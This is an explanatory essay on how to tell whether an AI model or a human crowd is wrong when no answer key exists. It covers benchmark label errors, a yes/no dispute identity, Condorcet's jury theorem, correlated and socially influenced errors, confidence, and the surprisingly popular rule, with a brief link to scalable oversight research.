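# Telling model error from crowd error when there is no answer key

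## When a model and a crowd disagree

Researchers measure an AI model's accuracy by comparing its answers with an answer key, a trusted record of the correct answers. Many tasks have no answer key. To find out whether a social media post is hateful, or whether a paragraph of medical advice contains a mistake, researchers usually have to ask people, who sometimes get it wrong. So when a model disagrees with the answer most people give, either the model or the majority may be wrong, and often there is no independent evidence to show which.

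A crowd is a group of respondents who answer the same question, and the consensus is the answer most of them give, whether or not it is correct. The respondents are usually people, though language models can form a crowd too. Researchers use several methods to try to judge between a model and a crowd without an answer key. Most of these methods come from statistics and economics and were designed for human respondents.

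### The usual way of marking a model

In the standard procedure, researchers hire a few people, called annotators, to answer every question, take the majority answer as correct, and report how often the model gives it. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, had three annotators judge each post and used their majority vote as the "ground truth", another name for an answer key. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, applies the same idea to its grader, which is itself a language model (an LLM judge). The evidence that the grader works is an "accuracy" of 92.67%, which measures its agreement with human annotators on a sample of answers that both had graded.

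Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, defined accuracy and agreement as separate probabilities. Accuracy is the chance that the model's label matches the true label, which nobody observes. Agreement is the chance that it matches the combined human label, which can be measured. They noted that the two had been confused in many benchmarks. The confusion does little harm while people are far better than the model at the task. Once the model is about as good as the crowd, a fair share of its recorded errors will be questions it got right. Even a model that always gave the true answer would be marked wrong wherever the consensus is false, and its score wouldn't show whether the model or the crowd had made the mistakes.

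Larson and Leach (2026) show how much this can distort a score in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard benchmark for sorting documents into types such as letters, invoices and memos, and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. A flawless classifier would therefore score about 89.5%, yet the best published score is 98.8%. If wrong labels are as common in the test pages as in the whole collection, the classifier with that score must be repeating the wrong label on at least 9% of test pages. It could learn these labels because the training pages contain the same kinds of mistake, and about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The documents come from a litigation archive and nobody voted on their labels, but the arithmetic would be the same for labels set by consensus.

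In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. The language model GPT-5 searched the same text. Measured against the sections on which the annotators all agreed, the model's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct according to the answer key) was 2%, which made it look useless. Cecil and Freedman then sent the contested sections to medical experts for adjudication, a second and more careful judgment. With the experts' verdicts in the key, the precision of the same alarms was 90%.

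I would not take the 90% at face value.

The experts read the model's and the annotators' comments before reaching a verdict, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they nearly always agreed that an error was present, and after correcting for chance, their agreement was close to zero. Even if we discount the experts' verdicts heavily, the figure is still far from 2%.

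### What a disagreement can mean

When a model disagrees with the consensus, the model may be wrong or the crowd may be wrong. Ordinary marking counts the disagreement as the model's error. If the question allows more than two answers, both may be wrong, as when the model says the capital of Australia is Melbourne, the crowd says Sydney, and the correct answer is Canberra. The question may also have no single right answer, in which case there is no error to assign.

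When many models disagree with a label, that is a decent sign that the label is wrong, but not proof. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a category label for each, because other researchers had twice had people relabel its 50,000 validation images. All 66 image classifiers in one group disagreed with the original label on the same 1,892 images. By the newer relabeling, the original label was wrong for 61% of those images, against 11.1% of the whole set. It was correct for the other 39%, but most of those (26% of the 1,892) showed several objects that deserved a label. If a picture shows both a dog and a sofa and its label is "sofa", a classifier that answers "dog" has hardly made a mistake.

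This kind of ambiguity is also common in language. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be what talks. The paper treats labeling as a form of measurement. In the simpler version of its model, each item has one true label, and an annotator can miss it because the item is hard, because the annotator has a lasting bias or lacks expertise, or because of a passing lapse such as fatigue. In the other version, the true label can differ between annotators, which suits questions such as whether a remark is hateful.

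*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also distinguishes annotation error from genuine human variation. It cites a finding that more than 30% of the examples in two human preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. A majority vote hides both the disagreement and its cause. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models tend to agree more closely with the majority vote of human coders than with individual coders. This closer match need not mean better labels, because the vote may have overridden a defensible minority reading.

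A faulty question or a clumsy grader can also create a spurious dispute. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine problems on which every attempt by a leading model had been marked wrong. Across three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression (√6/18)P. The audit covered only problems with no accepted attempt, where faulty keys are likely to be concentrated, so the proportion is weak evidence about disagreements in general.

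### Who wins a yes/no dispute

Questions with exactly two possible answers, one of them true, are the easiest to analyze. If the model and the consensus differ on such a question, exactly one of them is right. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong.

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the accuracy of the consensus, and d the disagreement rate, meaning the share of questions on which the two differ. Write x for the share of all questions on which only the model is right, y for the share on which only the crowd is right, and b for the share on which both are. Then:

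- x + y = d, since every dispute has one winner
- a = b + x
- c = b + y

Subtracting the last line from the one above it gives a − c = x − y. Adding that to the first line gives 2x = d + (a − c). Dividing by 2d gives the share of disputes that the model wins:

x/d = 1/2 + (a − c)/(2d)

The term b has dropped out, so the identity holds whether or not the model's and the crowd's errors are correlated.

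If a model is right 90% of the time, the consensus is right 80% of the time, and they disagree on 26% of questions, the formula gives the model a probability of 1/2 + 0.1/0.52, or about 69%, of being right when they disagree. In 100 questions there are 26 disagreements, and the model is right in 18 of them and the crowd in 8. The model makes half as many mistakes as the crowd but is still wrong in nearly a third of their disagreements. Ordinary marking, with the consensus as the answer key, would give the model 74 out of 100, with 72 marks for correct answers and 2 for making the same mistakes as the crowd.

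Other combinations are possible, and the table sets some of them side by side, per 100 questions.

| Model right | Crowd right | Disputes | Only model right | Only crowd right | Both wrong | Model's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 69% |
| 90 | 80 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 86% |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 80 | 90 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 31% |

If the model stays 90% accurate and the crowd 80%, then the less often they disagree, the larger the share of disagreements in which the model is right. But there are also more questions that both get wrong, and nobody has a reason to check those.

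### What the disagreement rate leaves open

Without an answer key, an observer can count the disputes but can't fill in the rest of the table. A dispute rate of 26% fits both a model that wins 69% of its disputes and one that loses 69% of them. But at least one party is wrong in every dispute, so the two error rates must add up to at least 26%, and the less accurate party must be wrong on at least 13% of the questions. Agreement is less informative. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, but complete agreement rules out no possible evaluation of the pair, since they could be right about everything or wrong about everything.

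Even someone who knew all three quantities would have only an average. Siding with the model every time would be correct in 18 of 26 disputes, but they wouldn't know which 8 were the exceptions. Judging a particular dispute takes evidence about that dispute, and the standard way to use it is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much more likely the evidence is if one side is right than if the other is. Suppose the vote on one question was nearly unanimous, and such votes occur in 60% of the disputes the crowd wins but only 20% of those the model wins. The odds for the model begin at 18 to 8. The evidence is a third as likely if the model is right, so the odds fall to 6 to 8. The model's chance of being right drops from 69% to about 43%, which makes the crowd more likely to be right.

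The identity also works in reverse. If s is the model's share of disputes, then a − c = d(2s − 1), so a trustworthy judge who settles a fair sample of the disputes can estimate the gap in accuracy without checking any question on which the two sides agree. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two language models check news summaries for claims that the source article did not support. In one dataset, the models gave the same verdict on 215 summaries and contradicted the human label on 21 of those. Adjudicators backed the models in 15 of the 21 cases and the label in 6. By the identity, that would put the models about four percentage points ahead on the 215 summaries. However, the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' reasons, which probably made them more likely to side with the models.

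Settling the disputes between a model and a crowd can show the difference in their accuracy but not how accurate either one is, because errors that both share produce no dispute. Guo's results on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify, illustrate this. When Guo kept the original labels for its ImageNet images and also accepted the relabelers' answers, the best model's score rose by 8 points. When he accepted only the relabelers' answers, on the images where they found anything in ImageNet's categories, the score rose by 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. This change made 26% of the model's supposed errors correct, but it also made 13% of its supposed successes wrong, because the model and the original labels had both named things that were not in the picture.

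### Where answers come from, and why it matters for oversight

Most methods for doing better rest on an account of how respondents arrive at their answers. These accounts usually give each respondent a private signal, a piece of evidence that others may lack. Suppose two doctors both know that one in ten patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, but one has listened to the patient's chest and the other has seen an X-ray. If both start from that figure and apply Bayes' rule, they can reach different conclusions only because their signals differ. The strong assumption that everyone starts from the same probabilities is called the common prior. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score language models by how well one model's answer helps to predict another's. They regard the common prior as the main obstacle to using their method in practice, since people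 have different lives and models may learn from different data.

Many methods also assume conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing whether one respondent erred doesn't help predict whether another did. In the table's top row, the model errs on 10% of questions and the crowd on 20%, and their errors coincide on 2%. Independence predicts the same overlap (0.1 × 0.2) if each side's error rate is the same on "yes" and "no" questions. With 14 disputes, the errors coincide on 8%, four times as often. Correlated errors like these can make a method that assumes independence badly overconfident.

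Much of the current interest in these methods comes from scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. The term's emphasis has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, about making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Supervisors who lack time can at least check a few answers properly, but those who lack ability may mark good answers wrong even if they check every one. Training makes this worse, because rewarding a model for matching a mistaken consensus encourages it to learn the mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*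 (2026) lists as an open research problem how to keep oversight reliable when humans make systematic errors.

The disagreement rate doesn't show whether a model is better or worse, so every method needs more information. The surprisingly popular rule and Bayesian truth serum use respondents' predictions of how others will answer, on the assumption that people who know an unpopular truth often also know that it is unpopular. Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction attach payments or training rewards to the answers, so that honest reporting earns the most if others are honest too. Statistical methods estimate each respondent's accuracy from who agrees with whom across many questions. The remaining option is to find judges who know more or can take longer, which requires a way to recognize better judges when the answers are in doubt.

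## How crowds come to be wrong

A crowd's answer can be better than nearly every member's, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel. When the mistakes don't cancel, the consensus can be wrong no matter how many people share it, and the votes often look the same in both cases.

### Why averaging and voting can work

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) analyzed 787 of the guesses and reported a median of 1,207 pounds and an actual weight of 1,198. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) checked Galton's worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the mean of the guesses.

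The individual guesses were much worse than that. They had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and since their mean was exactly right, 62 pounds is also the size of a typical error. An identity called the diversity prediction theorem describes the relationship:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't explain why a crowd should be right. If every visitor had guessed 100 pounds more, the spread would have been the same and the mean 100 pounds too high. Errors cancel only if people are about as likely to guess too high as too low, and Galton's competitors had reason to guess well. Perry-Coste (1907) wrote *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* from Cornwall, where such contests were popular, and suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and others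 who worked with cattle.

For yes/no questions the classic result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n people vote (with n odd), that each has the same probability p of being right, and that they decide independently. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is above one half, P rises toward 1 as the crowd grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

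Two extra voters can change the result only if the vote so far has a margin of one. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, corrections outnumber new errors by three to two; at 40%, the ratio is reversed. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) works out how this affects a mixed set of questions. The paper concerns repeated calls to a language model, but the mathematics is the same for people. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on 70 questions out of 100 and 40% of the time on the other 30. One person gets 75 right on average. Three people voting get about 79, but 101 people get only about 71, because the large crowd gets nearly all of the 70 questions right and nearly all of the 30 wrong.

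Real crowds also get many questions wrong. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected more than 100 answers per question in each version of the experiment. On the multiple-choice questions, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time. The crowd still did better than most individuals, ranking on average at the 60th percentile of respondents on a single multiple-choice question and at the 87th over a whole topic of 20 questions. It ranked higher over a topic because it was more consistent than individuals, and even people who did well overall missed some questions. Its rank rose least in topics such as estimating countries' populations, where some people reliably knew more than the rest. But a good average does little to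 settle a dispute over one answer, because that answer may be among the 28% that the crowd got wrong.

### A bias that most people share

The jury theorem implies that a larger crowd is more likely to reach a wrong majority answer when most people find that answer more attractive than the right one. Nearly everyone may mistake Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania because they know it as a large, famous city, even if none of them consult each other.

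Fans betting on American football kept such a bias even after a warning. A bookmaker's point spread gives the weaker team a head start, so a bet on the favorite pays only if the favorite wins by more than the spread. In a season-long experiment reported in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), fans wagered more than $20,000 against spreads that put favorites at a disadvantage. The crowd bet on favorites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage, and the bias grew as the season went on. When people instead estimated the difference in points, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. It seems that the fans had the relevant knowledge, and that choosing a side led them to neglect it.

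A yes/no vote can't reveal this kind of error. A large crowd will split about 60 to 40 for the right answer if each person has a 60% chance of being right, and about 60 to 40 for the wrong answer if each has a 40% chance. In the second case, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Asking the question in a second way can sometimes expose the error. If bettors expect the favorite to win by four points on average, but most of them back it to win by more than seven, an observer can notice before the game that the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile.

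### Correlated errors

Shared bias and correlated errors are partly two descriptions of the same thing. In the example with 70 easier and 30 harder questions, everyone decides independently on each question, but across all 100 questions people tend to err on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.28 between any two people's errors. This makes the jury theorem difficult to apply, because it requires people to be right more than half the time and to err independently, both at once. The first condition is often plausible across many questions, and the second is often plausible on any one question.

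To see what correlation does to an average, suppose that n people's errors all have the same variance v, and that any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the crowd's average error is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent people it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective crowd size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

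| Correlation r | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of r = 0.2, a hundred people count as about five independent people, and so do a thousand. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent voters is right only about 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101. Even this estimate can be too high, because the formula describes the spread of the vote, not the chance that the majority is right. In the mixed set of questions, r = 0.28, so a crowd of any size counts as at most 3.6 independent people. Three independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would have a correct majority on 84% of questions, but a very large crowd gets only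 70%.

Two crowd members' errors can have a correlation of 0.2 even if each member follows a shared cue less than half the time. *The wisdom of stalemates*, a study of how animal groups decide, includes a model in which each member can use a correlated cue or an uncorrelated one. Suppose the two cues are equally reliable, the correlated cue is identical for everyone, and each member follows it 45% of the time. Two members will both follow it about 20% of the time (0.45²), and then they are right or wrong together. Otherwise their errors are independent, so the correlation is about 0.2.

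A crowd can be wrong even when its members work alone. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six figures about Switzerland. The students gave their first estimates without seeing anyone else's. The median of these estimates was too low on all six questions, and by more than half on three of them (the length of the border with Italy and the numbers of rapes and assaults in 2006). If each median had been equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the chance of all six being low would have been about 1 in 64. Asking more students of the same kind would have made the medians more precise without correcting this error.

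Correlated errors can be detected over many questions. If 100 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the share who are right varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 22 points, so the votes are lopsided far more often. Simoiu and colleagues cite a study of engineering designs in which Burnap's team found clusters of consistently wrong evaluators alongside a cluster of experts. Agreement can reveal the clusters, but identifying the experts takes other evidence. Choosing people whose mistakes have different causes helps more than choosing more people. Twenty people with a correlation of 0.02 count as about 14 independent people, while a thousand people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 5.

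### Shared information counted many times

A crowd can also be wrong when each of its members reasons sensibly. Suppose a newspaper reports 1,200 cases of an illness in a town where the true number is 1,000. Each of 100 residents has read the report and has a private signal, such as what the local doctor said. The private signals differ, but they average 1,000. If the report and each private signal are equally reliable, each resident's best estimate is the average of the two. The average of their answers is then 1,100, and would be the same with a million residents. Someone who could see all the evidence would count the newspaper report only once among 101 items and arrive at about 1,002.

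In one version of their experiment, Simoiu and colleagues showed people the crowd's answer so far before they gave their own. The first three respondents to each question saw nothing, and everyone after that saw the three most popular answers, or the running median if the answer was a number. This lowered the crowd's score on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. If the first three answers were poor, the crowd did not recover, even though people could see how few responses the early consensus was based on. In another version, people saw only the three most recent answers, which changed from one respondent to the next, and the crowd did no worse than when people saw nothing.

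The harm was less clear for numerical questions. The running median lowered the crowd's average rank among individual respondents from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, but the crowd's average error fell from 22% to 19% of the true value.

No one can tell from the votes alone how much of a consensus comes from one shared source. In the newspaper example, the answers cluster around 1,100 much as they would if 1,100 were correct. Respondents may know more about this than anyone can learn from their votes, because someone who has read a popular report can guess how it will affect other people's answers. The surprisingly popular rule relies on such guesses.

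### Answers that influence each other

The students in Zurich then answered each question four more times. They sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. For two of the six questions, they learned nothing about the others' estimates. For another two, they saw the group's mean from the previous round, and for the other two, they saw every member's estimates.

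Lorenz and colleagues found that estimates converged in groups given social information but did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. When 12 estimates are sorted, the truth is most central if six fall on each side of it, and social information reduced the number on the smaller side by about one. Students who saw social information still became more confident than those who saw none. Anyone who then consulted such a group would find close agreement and high confidence, but would have less reason to trust either than before the students saw that information.

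Farrell objected that the students' individual estimates had improved, and so had their earnings. In Rauhut (2011), *Reply to Farrell*, the original team accepted the improvement and explained it with the diversity prediction theorem. If the spread of the estimates shrinks while the error of their average stays the same, the average individual error has to fall. Listening to others was therefore good for each student, but it made the group less useful to an outsider who wanted 12 separate opinions.

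Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) offer a stronger defense. They placed people in networks of 40, collected independent answers, and then let them revise after seeing information about others' answers, while a control group revised alone. They found that social influence reliably improved the group's estimate in decentralized networks, where no member has outsized influence.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) tried to reconcile conflicting results on social influence by reanalyzing four experiments with 2,885 participants. The effect depended on how centralized the influence was and how the first estimates were distributed. Groups did better with some members having more influence than others when most estimates were low and a few were enormous, and better with equal influence when the estimates were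 closer to a bell curve. Anyone with the first estimates can check their distribution without an answer key.

Part of the benefit probably depends on which average the researchers use. Almaatouq and colleagues judged each group by its ordinary mean, which a few huge guesses can distort, so anything that reins in those guesses will make the group look wiser. In the Zurich data, the ordinary mean of the first estimates put Switzerland's population density at 2,644 people per square kilometer. The true figure was 184, and the median estimate was 130. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses much less weight, and found little for social influence to improve.

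These experiments concern numbers, but a vote between fixed answers has no extreme guesses to moderate. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory groups whose members could revise their answers after seeing other people's. The groups were prone to error when a question suggested a single compelling but false answer. Participants who first said they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong at the start.

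Researchers who keep everyone's first answer can see the answers converge and use the earlier ones instead, but if they have only the final answers, influence looks like ordinary agreement. Recruiting more people doesn't help if the newcomers see the same answers as everyone else.

### Confidence that follows the consensus

Giving more weight to people who are sure of their answers is unlikely to correct a crowd's error, because people tend to be more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it is right. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, separated general-knowledge questions that most people got right from those that most got wrong. Higher confidence went with correct answers in the first group and wrong answers in the second. Confident answers are more often correct overall only because the popular answer is usually correct. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern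 in perceptual judgments.

Koriat proposes that people draw on a common stock of considerations, and that their confidence reflects how consistently the ones that come to mind favor one answer. Suppose 70% of the considerations about some question favor the wrong answer. Each person thinks of three at random, chooses the answer that most of them favor, and feels sure if all three agree. About 78% of people will choose wrongly, and 44% of them will feel sure, compared with only 12.5% of those who choose correctly. Counting only the votes of people who feel sure therefore raises the wrong answer's share from 78% to 93%.

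Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, paired up participants' answers and took the more confident answer from each pair. The selected answers were more accurate than those of the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but less accurate than individuals' answers on questions that most people got wrong.

This makes confidence hard to use for settling disputes between a crowd and a good model. Confidence is useful across a whole test because the crowd is right about most of it. But if the model is right in 69% of the disputes, as in the earlier example, then the crowd is wrong on those questions, and its confidence is higher for the wrong answer. The confidence ratings don't show that this reversal has happened, and a larger crowd would only measure the misleading pattern more precisely.

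### Careless and strategic answers

Some answers do not reflect what a person believes. Lorenz and colleagues removed ten values from their data. Five came from one student who had apparently confused meters with kilometers, giving estimates 1,000 times larger than the next largest. Four were jokes by students who entered a huge number to see how far it would move the group's mean or the lines on the screen. If 11 people say a border is 734 kilometers long and a twelfth enters 734,000, the mean is about 61,840 kilometers, but the median is still 734.

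Mistakes like that are easy to spot among numbers, but a careless "yes" looks the same as a considered one. Random carelessness is the one failure that a larger crowd corrects. If people who would be right 60% of the time answer at random half the time, their accuracy drops to 55%, and a majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time instead of 98%. With about 400 voters, the majority's accuracy returns to 98%.

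Careless answers do more damage when they all lean the same way, for example because hurried people pick the first option. Strategic voters have the same effect if they want a particular result. When honest voters split 60 to 40 in favor of the right answer, a bloc of just over a sixth of all voters can give the wrong answer a majority. The same fraction is enough in a crowd of 600 or 6,000, so enlarging the crowd helps only if the bloc grows more slowly than the crowd. The bloc's votes may look like an ordinary difference of opinion unless the same people vote together on many questions.

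Payment can give respondents a reason to be honest and make an effort. Lorenz and colleagues paid students according to how close their answers were to the truth, so the students had nothing to gain by misleading one another, though a few still gave joke answers. But paying for accuracy requires an answer key. Without one, payments have to depend on what other respondents report.

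## How the surprisingly popular rule works

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed the surprisingly popular rule. Researchers ask each respondent which answer is right and what percentage of the other respondents will choose each answer. They count the votes, average the predictions, and choose the answer that got more votes than people predicted. This "surprisingly popular" answer may not be the most popular one.

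On a yes/no question, only one answer can get more votes than predicted, because if "yes" gets more, "no" must get fewer. The rule works on a single question and needs no record of who has been right before.

### The Philadelphia example

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, not Philadelphia. To show how predictions can expose the common mistake, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. Respondents know how people would vote in each world but not which world they live in. The numbers are:

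- Before considering any private signal, everyone gives "yes" a probability of 7/12.
- If "yes" is true, 20/21 of people (95%) vote yes.
- If "yes" is false, 2/3 of people (67%) vote yes, because some of the others have heard of Harrisburg.

Each person's own vote reflects their private signal, so they can use it to update the 7/12. For someone who votes yes, Bayes' rule gives

P(yes is true) = (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

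The same calculation for someone who votes no gives "yes" a probability of 1/6, so no voters are 5/6 sure that they are right. Each person then predicts the vote by weighting the two worlds by how likely they think each one is:

- A yes voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86% voting yes.
- A no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71% voting yes.

Since Philadelphia is not the capital, two thirds of the crowd vote yes and one third vote no. The average prediction for the yes vote is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%. "Yes" gets only 67%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer even though it lost the vote two to one.

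The no voters are the expert minority, who know the right answer and expect to be outvoted. Each group expects more support for its own answer than the other group expects that answer to get. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites psychological research in which real people's predictions also lean toward their own answer, as if they were treating themselves as a sample of one.

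### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues compare this question with a second one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. It is, and most people say so. In their model, the votes and confidence are exactly the same as for the Philadelphia question.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes votes if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
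| Yes votes if "yes" is false | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes voters' prediction of yes votes | 86% | 50% |
| No voters' prediction of yes votes | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence are the same in both columns, so a rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong. Weighting each vote by confidence gives "yes" twice, which is wrong for Philadelphia. Choosing the answer whose supporters are most confident gives "no" twice, which is wrong for Columbia. Only the vote predictions differ, and using them gives the right answer to both questions.

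These two questions are not a freak case. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for any set of votes and confidence levels, any of the possible answers could be the right one. Their proof constructs a starting probability that would make a chosen answer right and still produce the same data. By Bayes' rule, this probability satisfies

1/P(answer) = sum, over each group of voters, of (the group's share of the crowd) / (the probability that the group gives the answer)

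If "yes" is right, the sum is (2/3)/(2/3) + (1/3)/(1/6) = 3, so "yes" began with a probability of 1/3, as in the Columbia column. If "no" is right, the sum is (2/3)/(1/3) + (1/3)/(5/6) = 2.4, so "no" began with a probability of 5/12 and "yes" with 7/12, as in the Philadelphia column. Koriat's experiments showed that people's confidence tends to follow the consensus, but this proof applies even to people who reason perfectly.

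The votes don't show how people would have voted if the other answer had been true. Researchers could ask respondents directly, but *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) cites evidence that people struggle with such hypothetical questions. Predicting how others will vote is easier, and the predictions contain some of the same information.

### Why the right answer beats its prediction

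Let t be the share of people who vote yes if "yes" is true, and f the share who vote yes if it is false. Assume that t is greater than f. Someone who gives "yes" a probability of q predicts a yes vote of

qt + (1 − q)f

This is a mixture of t and f, so it lies between them. The average prediction is a mixture too. If Q is the average probability that the crowd gives "yes", the average prediction is Qt + (1 − Q)f. The actual vote is not a mixture, because the crowd lives in only one of the two worlds. In a large crowd it will be very close to t or to f:

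- If "yes" is true, it beats its prediction by t − [Qt + (1 − Q)f] = (1 − Q)(t − f).
- If "yes" is false, it falls short of its prediction by [Qt + (1 − Q)f] − f = Q(t − f).

Unless everyone is certain of the truth, both differences are positive, so the rule picks the right answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) gives a short version of this proof for two answers. In the Philadelphia example, Q is 1/2 and t − f is 2/7, so "yes" falls short by 1/7, or about 14 percentage points.

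The assumption that t is greater than f follows from Bayes' rule if people vote sensibly. The ratio t/f equals the odds yes voters give "yes" divided by the odds everyone started with. Philadelphia's yes voters began at 7 to 5 and ended at 2 to 1, so "yes" must be 10/7 times as popular in the world where it is true as in the world where it is false. The ratio exceeds one whenever the people who vote for an answer think it is more likely than they did at the start.

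The rule in effect changes the share of votes an answer needs to win. If yes voters on the Philadelphia question predict 86% yes and no voters predict 71%, "yes" beats its prediction only if it gets more than 5/6 of the votes (83%). For Columbia, it needs only a third. These thresholds are the yes shares that someone with no private signal would expect, which for Philadelphia is 7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/6. A yes vote of 67% therefore falls short for Philadelphia but is more than enough for Columbia, whereas a majority vote would answer yes to both.

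### When the conditions fail

The proof relies on a common prior, here meaning that everyone knows how people would vote in each world. The rule still works if people disagree about which world is more likely, provided that the votes split as they expect, because every prediction still lies between t and f. The rule can fail when people misjudge t or f. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) describes a secret sect whose members believe that the world will end tomorrow. If 2% of people belong to the sect and the average prediction is that 1% will expect the end of the world, that answer is surprisingly popular.

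The expert minority can also make a mistake of this kind. McCoy warns about the curse of knowledge, which means assuming that other people know what you know. Suppose the no voters in the Philadelphia example think most people know that Harrisburg is the capital, and predict that only 25% of people will vote yes instead of 71%. The average prediction drops from 81% to about 65%, which is below the actual 67%, so the rule picks "yes" even though the experts voted correctly.

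Other errors do less damage. If everyone predicts the vote only for the world they think more likely, the average prediction for Philadelphia is 86% and "no" still wins. If some people find the prediction too hard and write down 50%, the result moves toward a majority vote, but "yes" wins only once about 46% of respondents, drawn equally from both sides, do this.

The rule also needs honest reports. A yes voter who wants "yes" to win can predict that nobody will vote for it, which makes the actual yes votes look more surprising. If 200 people in a crowd of 300 vote yes, 51 of them could reverse the Philadelphia result this way. Schoenebeck and Tao use the median prediction in their version of the rule, so more than half the crowd would have to lie. Bayesian truth serum instead pays people for honest answers and accurate predictions.

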